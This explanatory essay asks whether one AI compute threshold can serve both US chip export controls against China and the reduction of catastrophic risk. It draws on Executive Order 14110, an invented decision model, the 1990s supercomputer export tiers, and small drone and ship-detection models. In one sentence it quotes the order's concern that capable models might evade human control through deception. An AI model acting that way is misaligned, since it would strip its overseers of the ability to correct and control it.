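# Can one compute threshold mark both militarily useful and catastrophically dangerous AI?

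## What do compute thresholds measure, and which two aims do they serve?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a legal duty or restriction applies. Since October 2022 the United States has used these thresholds to decide which AI chips its companies may sell to China. For a little over a year, it also used them to decide which AI developers had to report to the government. The European Union uses one to identify models whose makers have extra duties.

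Governments use compute thresholds for two aims. The first, strategic denial, is to keep a rival state from gaining AI capabilities that could strengthen its armed forces, its intelligence services or its surveillance of its own citizens. The second, risk reduction, is to make it less likely that a very capable model, whoever builds it, helps to cause a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic. For both aims governments count arithmetic operations, but it is an open question whether one threshold can serve both.

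### What the numbers count

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Totals for large models have twenty-five or more zeros, so writers use powers of ten, such as 10^25.

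This total is easy to confuse with the machine's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, one A100 does 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶, a figure that recurs in American rules, would take about ten thousand A100s running constantly at their theoretical speed for a year.

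Export officials needed a measure of speed that treats different chips alike, because a chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, therefore uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that all the chip's processing units can do together. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a convention that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) spells out. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. For the A100, the product is 312 × 16, or 4,992. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length gets the same score.

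A government can draw its line at any of four points on the way from silicon to a working model.

The chip is the earliest point at which a compute threshold can apply. According to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, BIS set a threshold of 4,800 TPP in October 2023, and the A100 is just over it. A chip threshold applies to buyers before they have trained anything, but it doesn't cap total training compute, because a developer can still reach 10²⁶ operations with enough slower chips or enough time.

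For data centres, thresholds measure the combined speed of many connected chips. President Biden's executive order on AI required reporting of clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 320,000 A100s, enough in theory to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that BIS issued in November 2026 on data centres that rent computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the rule sets the threshold for such access at 12 million TPP.

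The remaining points are the training run, where the count is the total number of operations, and the finished model. A threshold on the run applies while the developer is still planning or training the model. The same total can also be used as a threshold on the finished model, to govern what happens to its weights, the parameter values that a thief or a customer could copy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS (2025) issued in the last days of the Biden administration, controlled the export of some closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

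Even a simple total is open to dispute, because developers keep improving a model after the main training run, known as pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used for everything a developer does to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so the choice of rule barely changed the total. Developers have since put far more compute into the later stages, especially reinforcement learning, so the choice now matters much more.

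### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators would presumably rather set thresholds by what a model can do, but they use compute because it rises with capability on average and is much easier to measure. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error on unseen material falls smoothly as training compute, data and parameters grow. Performance on real tasks improves less evenly. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. During its development, smaller versions scored close to zero at arithmetic until scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though all-or-nothing results are what matter for many purposes, such as avoiding a car crash.

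A developer can also calculate a model's training compute in advance, from the model's design and the amount of data, whereas its capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Developers have good reason to do this calculation, since Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024. Capability tests are also easier to game. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold will normally produce a weaker model.

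Algorithmic progress weakens that argument. Estimates collected in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggest that better methods are equivalent to a doubling of training compute about every nine months. The models at a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year, and a model just under it today may be as capable as one that needed far more compute than the threshold two years ago. Heim and Koessler fairly call this gradual progress rather than evasion, but either way, models as capable as those the regulator once caught can now fall below the threshold.

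Finally, compute depends on a physical supply chain. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a brief from a European think tank, points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, while advanced training needs thousands of chips in large, power-hungry buildings. The equipment for making the best chips comes from companies in only a few countries, chiefly the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Cloud companies already log chip-hours to bill their customers, so they can check a customer's total without inspecting the model.

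These advantages matter to different degrees for the two aims. A government pursuing denial relies most on the supply chain, because chips are easier to stop at a border than files. A government that wants early warning of dangerous models benefits more from being able to estimate compute before training, and from the high cost of compute, which keeps universities and small firms below the threshold.

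### The threshold as a first filter

Compute still does not measure danger directly. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Some models with huge training runs may be harmless, while some small specialised models may be dangerous. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible requirements, and that more burdensome ones should wait for a better measure.

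A developer that crosses the compute threshold has to notify the regulator and test its model. The test results, not the compute figure, then determine which safeguards are needed. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer may drop the precautions it took in the meantime. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency fully assesses the risk from a contaminant only after finding that its concentration has passed a set level.

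The Institute for Law and AI's article takes nearly the same view and calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Much of its case rests on the weaknesses of the alternative, capability testing. Evaluators have no standard method, different teams can reach different verdicts on the same model, and showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is far harder than showing that it has one.

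Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare compute thresholds with capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold specifies something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. US aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. They consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three but the least usable for AI at present, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities with any confidence. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capabilities and use compute as a first filter.

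As an exception, Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold may determine by itself whether a requirement applies if it is so high that only a handful of rich companies cross it. Their example is a requirement that large cloud providers check who their customers are. Otherwise, their account of thresholds as filters concerns duties on developers of general-purpose models. Export controls use thresholds differently. Regulators don't go on to examine the buyer's model, and the chip's score and destination largely determine whether it can be exported.

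Heim and Koessler also list the decisions a policymaker must make, in order: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric tracks those models, where on the metric to draw the line, and what to require above it. Policymakers set the threshold only at the fourth step, but strategic denial and risk reduction already differ at the first.

### Strategic denial: the chip controls of October 2022

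BIS gave its reasons for denial in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a class. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision-making, planning and logistics, and of autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also listed weapons design, including calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the use of AI surveillance tools on citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

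Several items on that list, such as simulating a nuclear explosion, need fast computers but no large AI model. BIS put more emphasis on AI models a year later, when it explained in its 2023 rule that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems.

When BIS set a performance threshold for chips, it already had end-use controls, which apply according to what an item is for or who will use it. In the 2022 rule, BIS argued that these controls lose force because the Chinese government deliberately joins civilian and military research, a policy known as military-civil fusion, so a seller often cannot tell where an item will end up. BIS made this argument about American help with Chinese chip-making, but it applies at least as well to the chips themselves, which helps explain why BIS did not simply forbid sales to the Chinese military.

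BIS presumed denial for most licence applications to export chips above the threshold to China. Under the 2023 rule, however, it presumed approval for most of the other countries covered, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) has since moved chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review for China if the applicant meets certain conditions.

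### Risk reduction: Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines "dual-use foundation models" by the harm they could do (Federal Register, 2023). Under this definition, such models could greatly lower the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for non-experts, enable powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery of software flaws, or evade human control through deception.

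The term "dual-use" can be confusing. In export control, as CFG explains, it describes an item with both civilian and military uses. Biden's order used it for dangers that could come from anyone, including from an American company's own product. Both the order and BIS's chip rules mention weapons of mass destruction, but BIS was concerned about a state modernising its nuclear arsenal, while the order addressed the risk that a model might help an amateur obtain such weapons.

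The order set provisional thresholds until the Commerce Department could work out better ones: 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A company above either threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. It did not need permission to train or release the model. The order also went beyond safety, telling the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. That provision is closer to the aims of the chip rules.

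President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

### How the aims differ

| | Strategic denial | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities matter | Whatever strengthens a rival's forces, weapons design, intelligence or surveillance, down to logistics and radar | Those that could lead to catastrophe: weapons of mass destruction in new hands, powerful cyberattacks, loss of human control |
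| Whose systems matter | The rival state's, and those of companies based there | Every developer's, domestic ones included |
| What crossing the line triggers | Refusal, or at least a presumption of it | Scrutiny: reports, tests, security measures |
| Whether the other side must cooperate | No, though other supplier countries must | Yes: developers must report, and other states need comparable rules |

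The 2022 chip controls were unilateral, and BIS said it would replace them if an international export-control regime adopted its own. The United States needed help from the other countries that make chip-making equipment, but not China's consent. Japan and the Netherlands joined the restrictions in 2023.

A catastrophe could begin with a model from any country, and the American government cannot inspect a training run in Shanghai without China's permission. CFG therefore argues that controls must be multilateral to lower the risk worldwide. It attributes the chip restrictions to the security rivalry between the United States and China rather than to any agreement on shared dangers. China responded to those restrictions in 2023 by limiting its own exports of rare-earth materials. In November 2026, EconoTimes reports, China's Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures, this time over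 the rule on remote access to data centres.

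## When could one threshold serve two aims?

Strategic denial and risk reduction concern different capabilities and developers. A government could still use one threshold for both if controls for each aim should start at the same amount of compute. That depends on how quickly military usefulness and catastrophic danger become more likely as training compute grows, and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

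### The best threshold for a single aim

Let x be the base-ten logarithm of a system's training compute, so x = 26 means 10^26 FLOP. Let M(x) be the probability that a system trained with that much compute is militarily useful to a rival, and C(x) the probability that it is catastrophically dangerous. We assume for now that both rise with x.

A government can make two kinds of mistake. It can leave alone a system that it should have controlled, at a cost a, or it can control a harmless one, at a cost b. If a system has probability p of being the kind the government worries about, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × a and controlling it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. Control becomes the cheaper choice once p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to

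p > b / (a + b)

The best threshold is therefore the x at which the probability reaches b/(a + b). That probability is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and one tenth if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a physician should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. A dangerous operation therefore requires stronger evidence of disease than a drug with mild side effects. In the same way, the break-even probability b depends on what a compute threshold triggers. Filing a report costs a developer fairly little, so a government can ask for reports while danger is still improbable. Refusing an export licence requires a higher probability of danger because it loses a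 sale and may send the buyer to another supplier. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light requirements to a crude measure is consistent with this reasoning.

Each aim has its own curve and its own values of a and b. The best thresholds for the two aims are the same only if M(x) reaches the military aim's b/(a + b) at the same x where C(x) reaches the catastrophic-risk aim's b/(a + b). This could happen, but only by coincidence.

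### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented, and estimates for real military and dangerous systems are a separate matter. Suppose that both probabilities follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

Here c is the centre, where the probability is one half, and k is the slope. In this example, military usefulness has c = 22 and k = 1, so half of all systems trained with 10^22 FLOP are useful to a rival, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Catastrophic danger has c = 26 and k = 2, so the same increase multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm for both aims, control should begin at a probability of one in five.

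A probability of one in five means odds of one to four, and the natural logarithm of 1/4 is about −1.39. Dividing this by the slope gives the distance from the centre. The best threshold is therefore 22 − 1.39, or about 20.6, for denial and 26 − 0.69, or about 25.3, for risk reduction. In FLOP, the two differ by a factor of nearly 50,000.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance that a system is militarily useful | Chance that it is catastrophically dangerous |
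|---|---|---|
| 10^20.6 | 20% | 0.002% |
| 10^21.6 | 40% | 0.015% |
| 10^23 | 73% | 0.25% |
| 10^25.3 | 96% | 20% |

Suppose the government compromises on 10^23, which is almost exactly halfway between 10^20.6 and 10^25.3 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that every tenfold band of compute contains 100 rival systems, plus another 100 systems from developers everywhere, whom the government watches only for catastrophic danger. Between 10^20.6 and 10^23, the government leaves about 239 rival systems alone, and 109 of them are militarily useful. Between 10^23 and 10^25.3, it imposes controls on about 231 systems to prevent a catastrophe, but only 11 of them are dangerous and the other 220 are false alarms.

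The compromise spares 130 useless rival systems and catches those 11 dangerous ones. Even with these benefits, it is worse than using two thresholds by the equivalent of about 480 extra false alarms.

The government could do better with a single threshold by choosing the one that minimizes the total loss. In this example that threshold is 10^21.6, which is much closer to the denial threshold. The extra loss then falls to about 360 false alarms. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the risk-reduction side, because all developers of systems between 10^21.6 and 10^25.3 now face controls that hardly any of those systems warrant.

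The weakest assumption is probably that misses are four times as bad as false alarms for both aims. An engineered epidemic could easily be worse than several hundred needless reports. If missing a dangerous system were about 400 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for risk reduction would fall to 10^23. The best threshold for denial would rise to 10^23 only if missing a military system were about a third as bad as a false alarm, which few supporters of export controls would accept. If missing a dangerous system were nearly 50,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for risk reduction would fall to 10^20.6. A government sufficiently afraid of catastrophe could therefore argue for one very low threshold for both aims.

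That argument depends on the far tail of an invented curve, where the probability of danger is one in 400 or one in 50,000. Nobody can currently measure probabilities that small for AI systems. The argument also needs b to stay small, which happens only if crossing the threshold triggers a light requirement, such as filing a report. A policy of denial can't be that light, because it works by refusing sales.

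### Why one rule struggles with two purposes

Legal theorists call these mistakes over-inclusion and under-inclusion. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), which summarises the account of rules in Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, treats a rule as a generalisation that serves some background justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless adults. Officials who follow a rule accept such results, because correcting every bad result by going back to the rule's purpose would mean deciding case by case and reducing the rule to a rule of thumb.

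Even a compute threshold with only one purpose will cover some systems it shouldn't and miss some it should. In the invented example, four out of five systems just above 10^25.3 are harmless. A second purpose makes this worse because correcting the threshold for one can make it less accurate for the other. A threshold of 10^23 is too high for denial and too low for risk reduction, so moving it either way reduces one error and increases the other.

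Schauer adds in a footnote that a rule that covers too much is easier to fix than one that covers too little. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule can admit a guide dog without much fuss, but extending the rule to bears and pigs looks like a larger claim of authority. Similarly, export officials can license a harmless sale above the threshold, but to stop a dangerous one below it they need some other legal power, such as an end-use control. This is a reason to set thresholds low and grant exceptions, though officials then have to examine many more cases and buyers have to wait.

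The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen studied a more general version of this problem. Governments often have several goals, such as high employment and balanced foreign payments, but directly control only a few things, such as tax rates. Tinbergen's *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952) treats the targets as given and the policy instruments as the unknowns in a system of equations. A government generally needs two independent instruments to reach two independent targets exactly. In the invented example, it has two targets, 10^20.6 and 10^25.3, but only one instrument, the threshold. It can choose a compromise such as 10^21.6, but it can't meet both targets exactly with one number.

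An instrument also has to affect its target. Suppose 30% of AI systems are militarily useful to a rival, whether they took 10^18 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Wherever the government draws the line, 30% of the systems above it and 30% of those below it will be useful. Since 30% is more than one in five, the government should control all of them. If the figure were 10%, it should control none. In either case, a compute threshold wouldn't help the government decide which systems to control, and neither would a second one. It would need a different kind of instrument, such as an end-use control.

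Different types of model can also have different curves within one aim. Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, evidently on the assumption that they become dangerous at much lower compute.

### Supercomputer controls in the 1990s

The United States faced a similar problem when it controlled supercomputer exports, because officials wanted one measure to serve several purposes. In 1991 the White House gave nuclear weapons and missiles as the main reasons for control, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush added code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare. But the controls concerned a machine's speed rather than the total compute of a training run, and they all aimed to keep computers from foreign buyers, so they can't show how one number would work for both rivals and domestic companies.

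The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer exports, and for seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. MTOPS is the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance, a formula adopted in 1990 by CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. The formula combined a computer's speed on several kinds of calculation, adjusted for the length of the numbers, into one score. It ignored software and the buyer's intended use.

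The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study of where the threshold should go next. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that a performance threshold is justified only if three premises hold. There must be important national security problems that people can't solve, or can solve only badly, without fast computers. Some countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. And officials must be able to control the machines. The study also stated the often implicit assumption that computing speed matters most for these problems and that one score can measure it.

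From the premises they derived two bounds. The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computers that officials could no longer control, because too many small, cheap machines were being sold through too many channels. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997. For the upper bound, they asked people who worked on military projects for the smallest machine that would do each job. Some jobs, such as processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Others, including military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. If the lower bound rose above the speed needed for every important military use, no valid threshold would remain.

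The two-curve model leaves out whether a government could enforce the threshold. In the invented example, the best threshold for denial was 10^20.6 FLOP. One Nvidia A100 chip could do that many operations in a little over two weeks at its theoretical speed, so no government could enforce it.

Goodman and colleagues also advised setting the threshold, within the bounds, just below a cluster of military uses and above the speeds at which most customers buy. On the two-curve model, this is where the probability of military use is about to rise steeply and there are few false alarms. They saw little reason to pick a number between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, because it would release the machines needed for a cluster of military uses in return for few extra sales.

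They found that the threshold's purposes already required different amounts of computing power. Nuclear weapons design and code-breaking had been its main justifications during the Cold War, but essentially all the basic work in both fields could now be done with less computing power than the threshold. Many of the uses that still needed faster machines were in military operations, such as defending ships against missiles. Officials could still set a threshold that protected some of these uses, but no enforceable threshold could protect them all.

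Military usefulness also varied by country. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described a 1998 Energy Department study of nuclear programmes. The study found that China stood to gain the most from faster computers, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could probably make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests in May 1998, which gave them data for their simulations. A country building its first, crude weapon needed only personal computers. No threshold would have helped with such countries, because faster computers were of practically no extra use to them at any speed the United States could hope to control.

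### One number becomes several

In January 1996 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, replaced the single supercomputer threshold with a system of country tiers. Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gives the limits:

| Tier | Examples | Fastest computer an exporter could sell without an individual licence |
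|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, countries of the former Soviet Union | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work; 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Virtually no sales |

This is roughly what Tinbergen's rule would recommend. The Bureau had several targets, so it added instruments, and in Tier 3 it set two limits for the same country, depending on the buyer. The reasons for the numbers also differed. The Bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and it thought that machines of 10,000 or more had a significant number of strategic uses. When GAO asked about the 2,000 limit, officials could not explain or document it, and the study they relied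 on had concluded that machines below 4,000 were already impossible to control.

Two limits for one country work only if sellers can tell the buyers apart. The 1996 rule relied on exporters to do this, and GAO reported that they often lacked the necessary information in countries such as China. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), companies exported high-performance computers without licences in 1997 to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military buyer in China. One Russian laboratory received 17 machines. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

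Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and gave the government ten days to object. The lower limit became a reporting threshold for civilian buyers as well, while the higher one still decided when they needed a licence. Officials could check the buyer against information that the seller didn't have. Heim and Koessler give compute thresholds for AI models much the same role. Checks after the sale were less useful because an inspector could confirm that a computer was still in the building, but normally not what it was calculating. China also did not allow such visits until at least 1998.

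### The dispute over the evidence

GAO found no empirical evidence for the 1995 study's claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues listed factors that make a machine hard to control, such as its size and the number sold, but gave only vague cut-offs for them and never estimated what control would cost. They also based their account of military uses on American projects. Their principal author told GAO that the government didn't have enough data on what other countries did with fast computers. The Defense Department did not do a threat assessment to fill that gap, because nobody had asked for one.

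GAO also disputed how freely available the machines were. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and Japan and Germany, the main foreign competitors, had similar controls. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that this Cold War view of the problem made little sense now that markets were global and porous.

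Events soon supported Goodman and colleagues on controllability. By 2000, engineers were linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, far above the new Tier 3 limit of 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the export control system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop anyone from connecting many slower ones. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that a cluster was harder to run than to build, so the limits may still have slowed some buyers.

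GAO's other complaint, that the government had never worked out what rivals could do at each speed, held up. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer returned to the problem in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They reported asking the national security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, and receiving few answers. When President Clinton raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, his report to Congress discussed 22 military applications. GAO counted 172 in the 1998 study that had run on machines at or below that speed, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. Some of those 47 might have run on slower machines too, so the count doesn't show how many applications the change put within reach, and Clinton's report did not estimate that number.

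### The numbers follow the market

The government kept raising the limits. In October 2000, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Federal Register, 2000) replaced the separate Tier 3 limits for civilian and military buyers with a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS. *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2001) raised that to 85,000 and merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. By March 2002 the limit was 190,000 (Federal Register, 2002), 27 times the civilian limit six years earlier.

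Officials chose these levels mainly by forecasting what the industry was about to sell in large numbers. In August 2000, for example, they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, and set the limit slightly higher. GAO told Congress in testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, that the government had yet to say clearly which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. The limit had begun as a judgement about military use, but it came to depend mostly on market forecasts, partly because a government can't control what every shop sells and partly because officials had good data on sales and almost none on rivals' weapons programmes. A single threshold for denial and risk reduction could likewise come to reflect mostly one aim if that aim is much easier to measure than the other.

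The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using Composite Theoretical Performance as its measure of computer performance in 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the measure gave cheap commodity computers too much credit, partly because it counted operations on short numbers, which could overstate a machine's scientific computing ability by as much as a factor of two. The measure also failed to separate these computers from vector machines, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and which BIS considered far more important for national security.

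The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies a vector machine's speed by 0.9 and any other machine's by 0.3. BIS still published one limit, now 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, but the weights turned it into two thresholds, about 0.83 trillion unweighted operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for an ordinary cluster.

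Total processing performance, the measure BIS now uses for AI chips, again fully counts operations on short numbers. Those operations mattered little for the simulations BIS had in mind in 2006, but they make up most of the computation in training AI models.

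## How much compute do militarily useful AI systems need?

GAO complained that nobody setting the supercomputer limits had worked out what rival states could do at each speed. Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think American officials have skipped the same step with AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that AI export controls wrongly assume that the threat to national security grows with the compute used to train large language models (LLMs), the text models behind chatbots. They say rivals can get useful weapons from small models trained for one task, using well-chosen data and widely available chips.

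Gupta and Reddie take their main examples from drones and ship detection, where it is easiest to argue that militarily useful AI needs little compute. Strategic denial also covers surveillance, intelligence, planning and weapons design, and some of that work needs far more compute.

### Drones and target recognition

Gupta and Reddie write that Ukraine's forces are deploying models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest LLMs. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones. Gupta and Reddie rate it at about one-fourteenth the power of an H200, which scores about 15,800 TPP. The Orin would therefore score about 1,100, less than a quarter of BIS's 4,800 threshold.

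They cite *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, based on dozens of interviews. The report supports their main point but not every detail. It describes Ukrainian firms training small models on small datasets for cheap chips, but it gives no parameter counts and mentions the Jetson Orin only in the Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German firm Quantum Systems. Attack drones often carry cheaper hardware. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera, a small computer and guidance software for $50 to $100. The pilot selects a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and the module flies the drone into it.

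Homing of this kind needs little processing power or memory because it is a predictable, specific task (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). Cost is another reason to keep the model small. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* saw no point in putting an expensive chip on a drone that flies once.

According to CSIS's interviewees, autonomous guidance raises the share of drone strikes that reach their target, meaning they land within a reasonable radius of it, from 10–20% to 70–80%. Some interviewees work for companies that sell the guidance, and highly skilled pilots already manage 30–50% by hand, but the gain for an average pilot is still large. In 2024, only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought were AI-enhanced. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance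 on at least half of its 2025 purchases, or about a million drones (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The model's size is better documented for a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which Ukrainian specialists have taken apart. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the drone, which carries a Jetson Orin and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free object detector whose standard versions have between about 2 million and 87 million parameters. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, so no operator could have steered them. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. However, the V2U does not reliably distinguish military from civilian targets. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked.

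The Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that reportedly cost about $300 at first, needs even less compute. Once the operator has chosen a target, its homing system follows a moving patch of strong contrast without classifying the object, and continues if jamming cuts the radio link. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

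### The ship-detection dataset

Gupta and Reddie's other main example is Zhousidun, a set of 608 images, mostly of American *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyers, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers. The name means "Zeus's Shield" and is the colloquial Chinese term for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, found the dataset on a public website, where an account apparently linked to ShanghaiTech University had posted it, probably by accident. To test its usefulness, they trained YOLOv8-large, a later model in the YOLO family, on 557 of the images, using ten Nvidia P100 chips.

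They do not give a total for training compute, but one can estimate it. The training run went through the 557 images 200 times. YOLOv8-large uses about 165 billion operations to process one image, and training takes roughly three times as many, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. The total is

557 × 200 × 165 billion × 3 ≈ 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP

This is nearly two million times less than 10^23. The ten P100s would have to run at their theoretical speed for about thirty years to reach that figure. A developer who first trained the same model with 500 passes over COCO, a public collection of about 118,000 everyday photographs, would use about 3 × 10^19, still more than three thousand times less than 10^23.

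The detector scored 0.93 on the 51 images that Gupta and colleagues had held back, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. On computer-generated pictures of a destroyer in the open ocean, its score fell to 0.45, and it found only 18% of the components from angles like a satellite's. Gupta and colleagues thought it unlikely that any military would field such a model. They expected a small number of real images and standard training methods to make it powerful, but did not test this.

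In 2024 Gupta and colleagues wrote that the maker of the Zhousidun dataset could have been a navy scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers. *The LLM Mirage* goes further than the evidence when it states that the dataset was created to train a model for identifying and targeting ship components. Zhousidun does show that compute is not the obstacle to building a ship detector. Good pictures of foreign destroyers from the angles a weapon would see are harder to get.

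### The cost of attack

Gupta and Reddie think small models matter because they change the exchange ratio, the cost of an attack compared with the cost of what it destroys. American forces depend on a limited number of very expensive ships, aircraft and missile defences, so a rival that can find and hit them with cheap drones does not need to match American data centres or frontier models. A small model that makes a drone more likely to hit could matter more in a war than a vastly larger model put to harmless use. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, regardless of training compute, and test for it with benchmarks.

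The Ukrainian figures show how guidance can lower the cost of a hit relative to the price of the target, which may be a tank that cost millions. If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $75 guidance module that raises the hit rate to 75% cuts the cost per hit to about $770.

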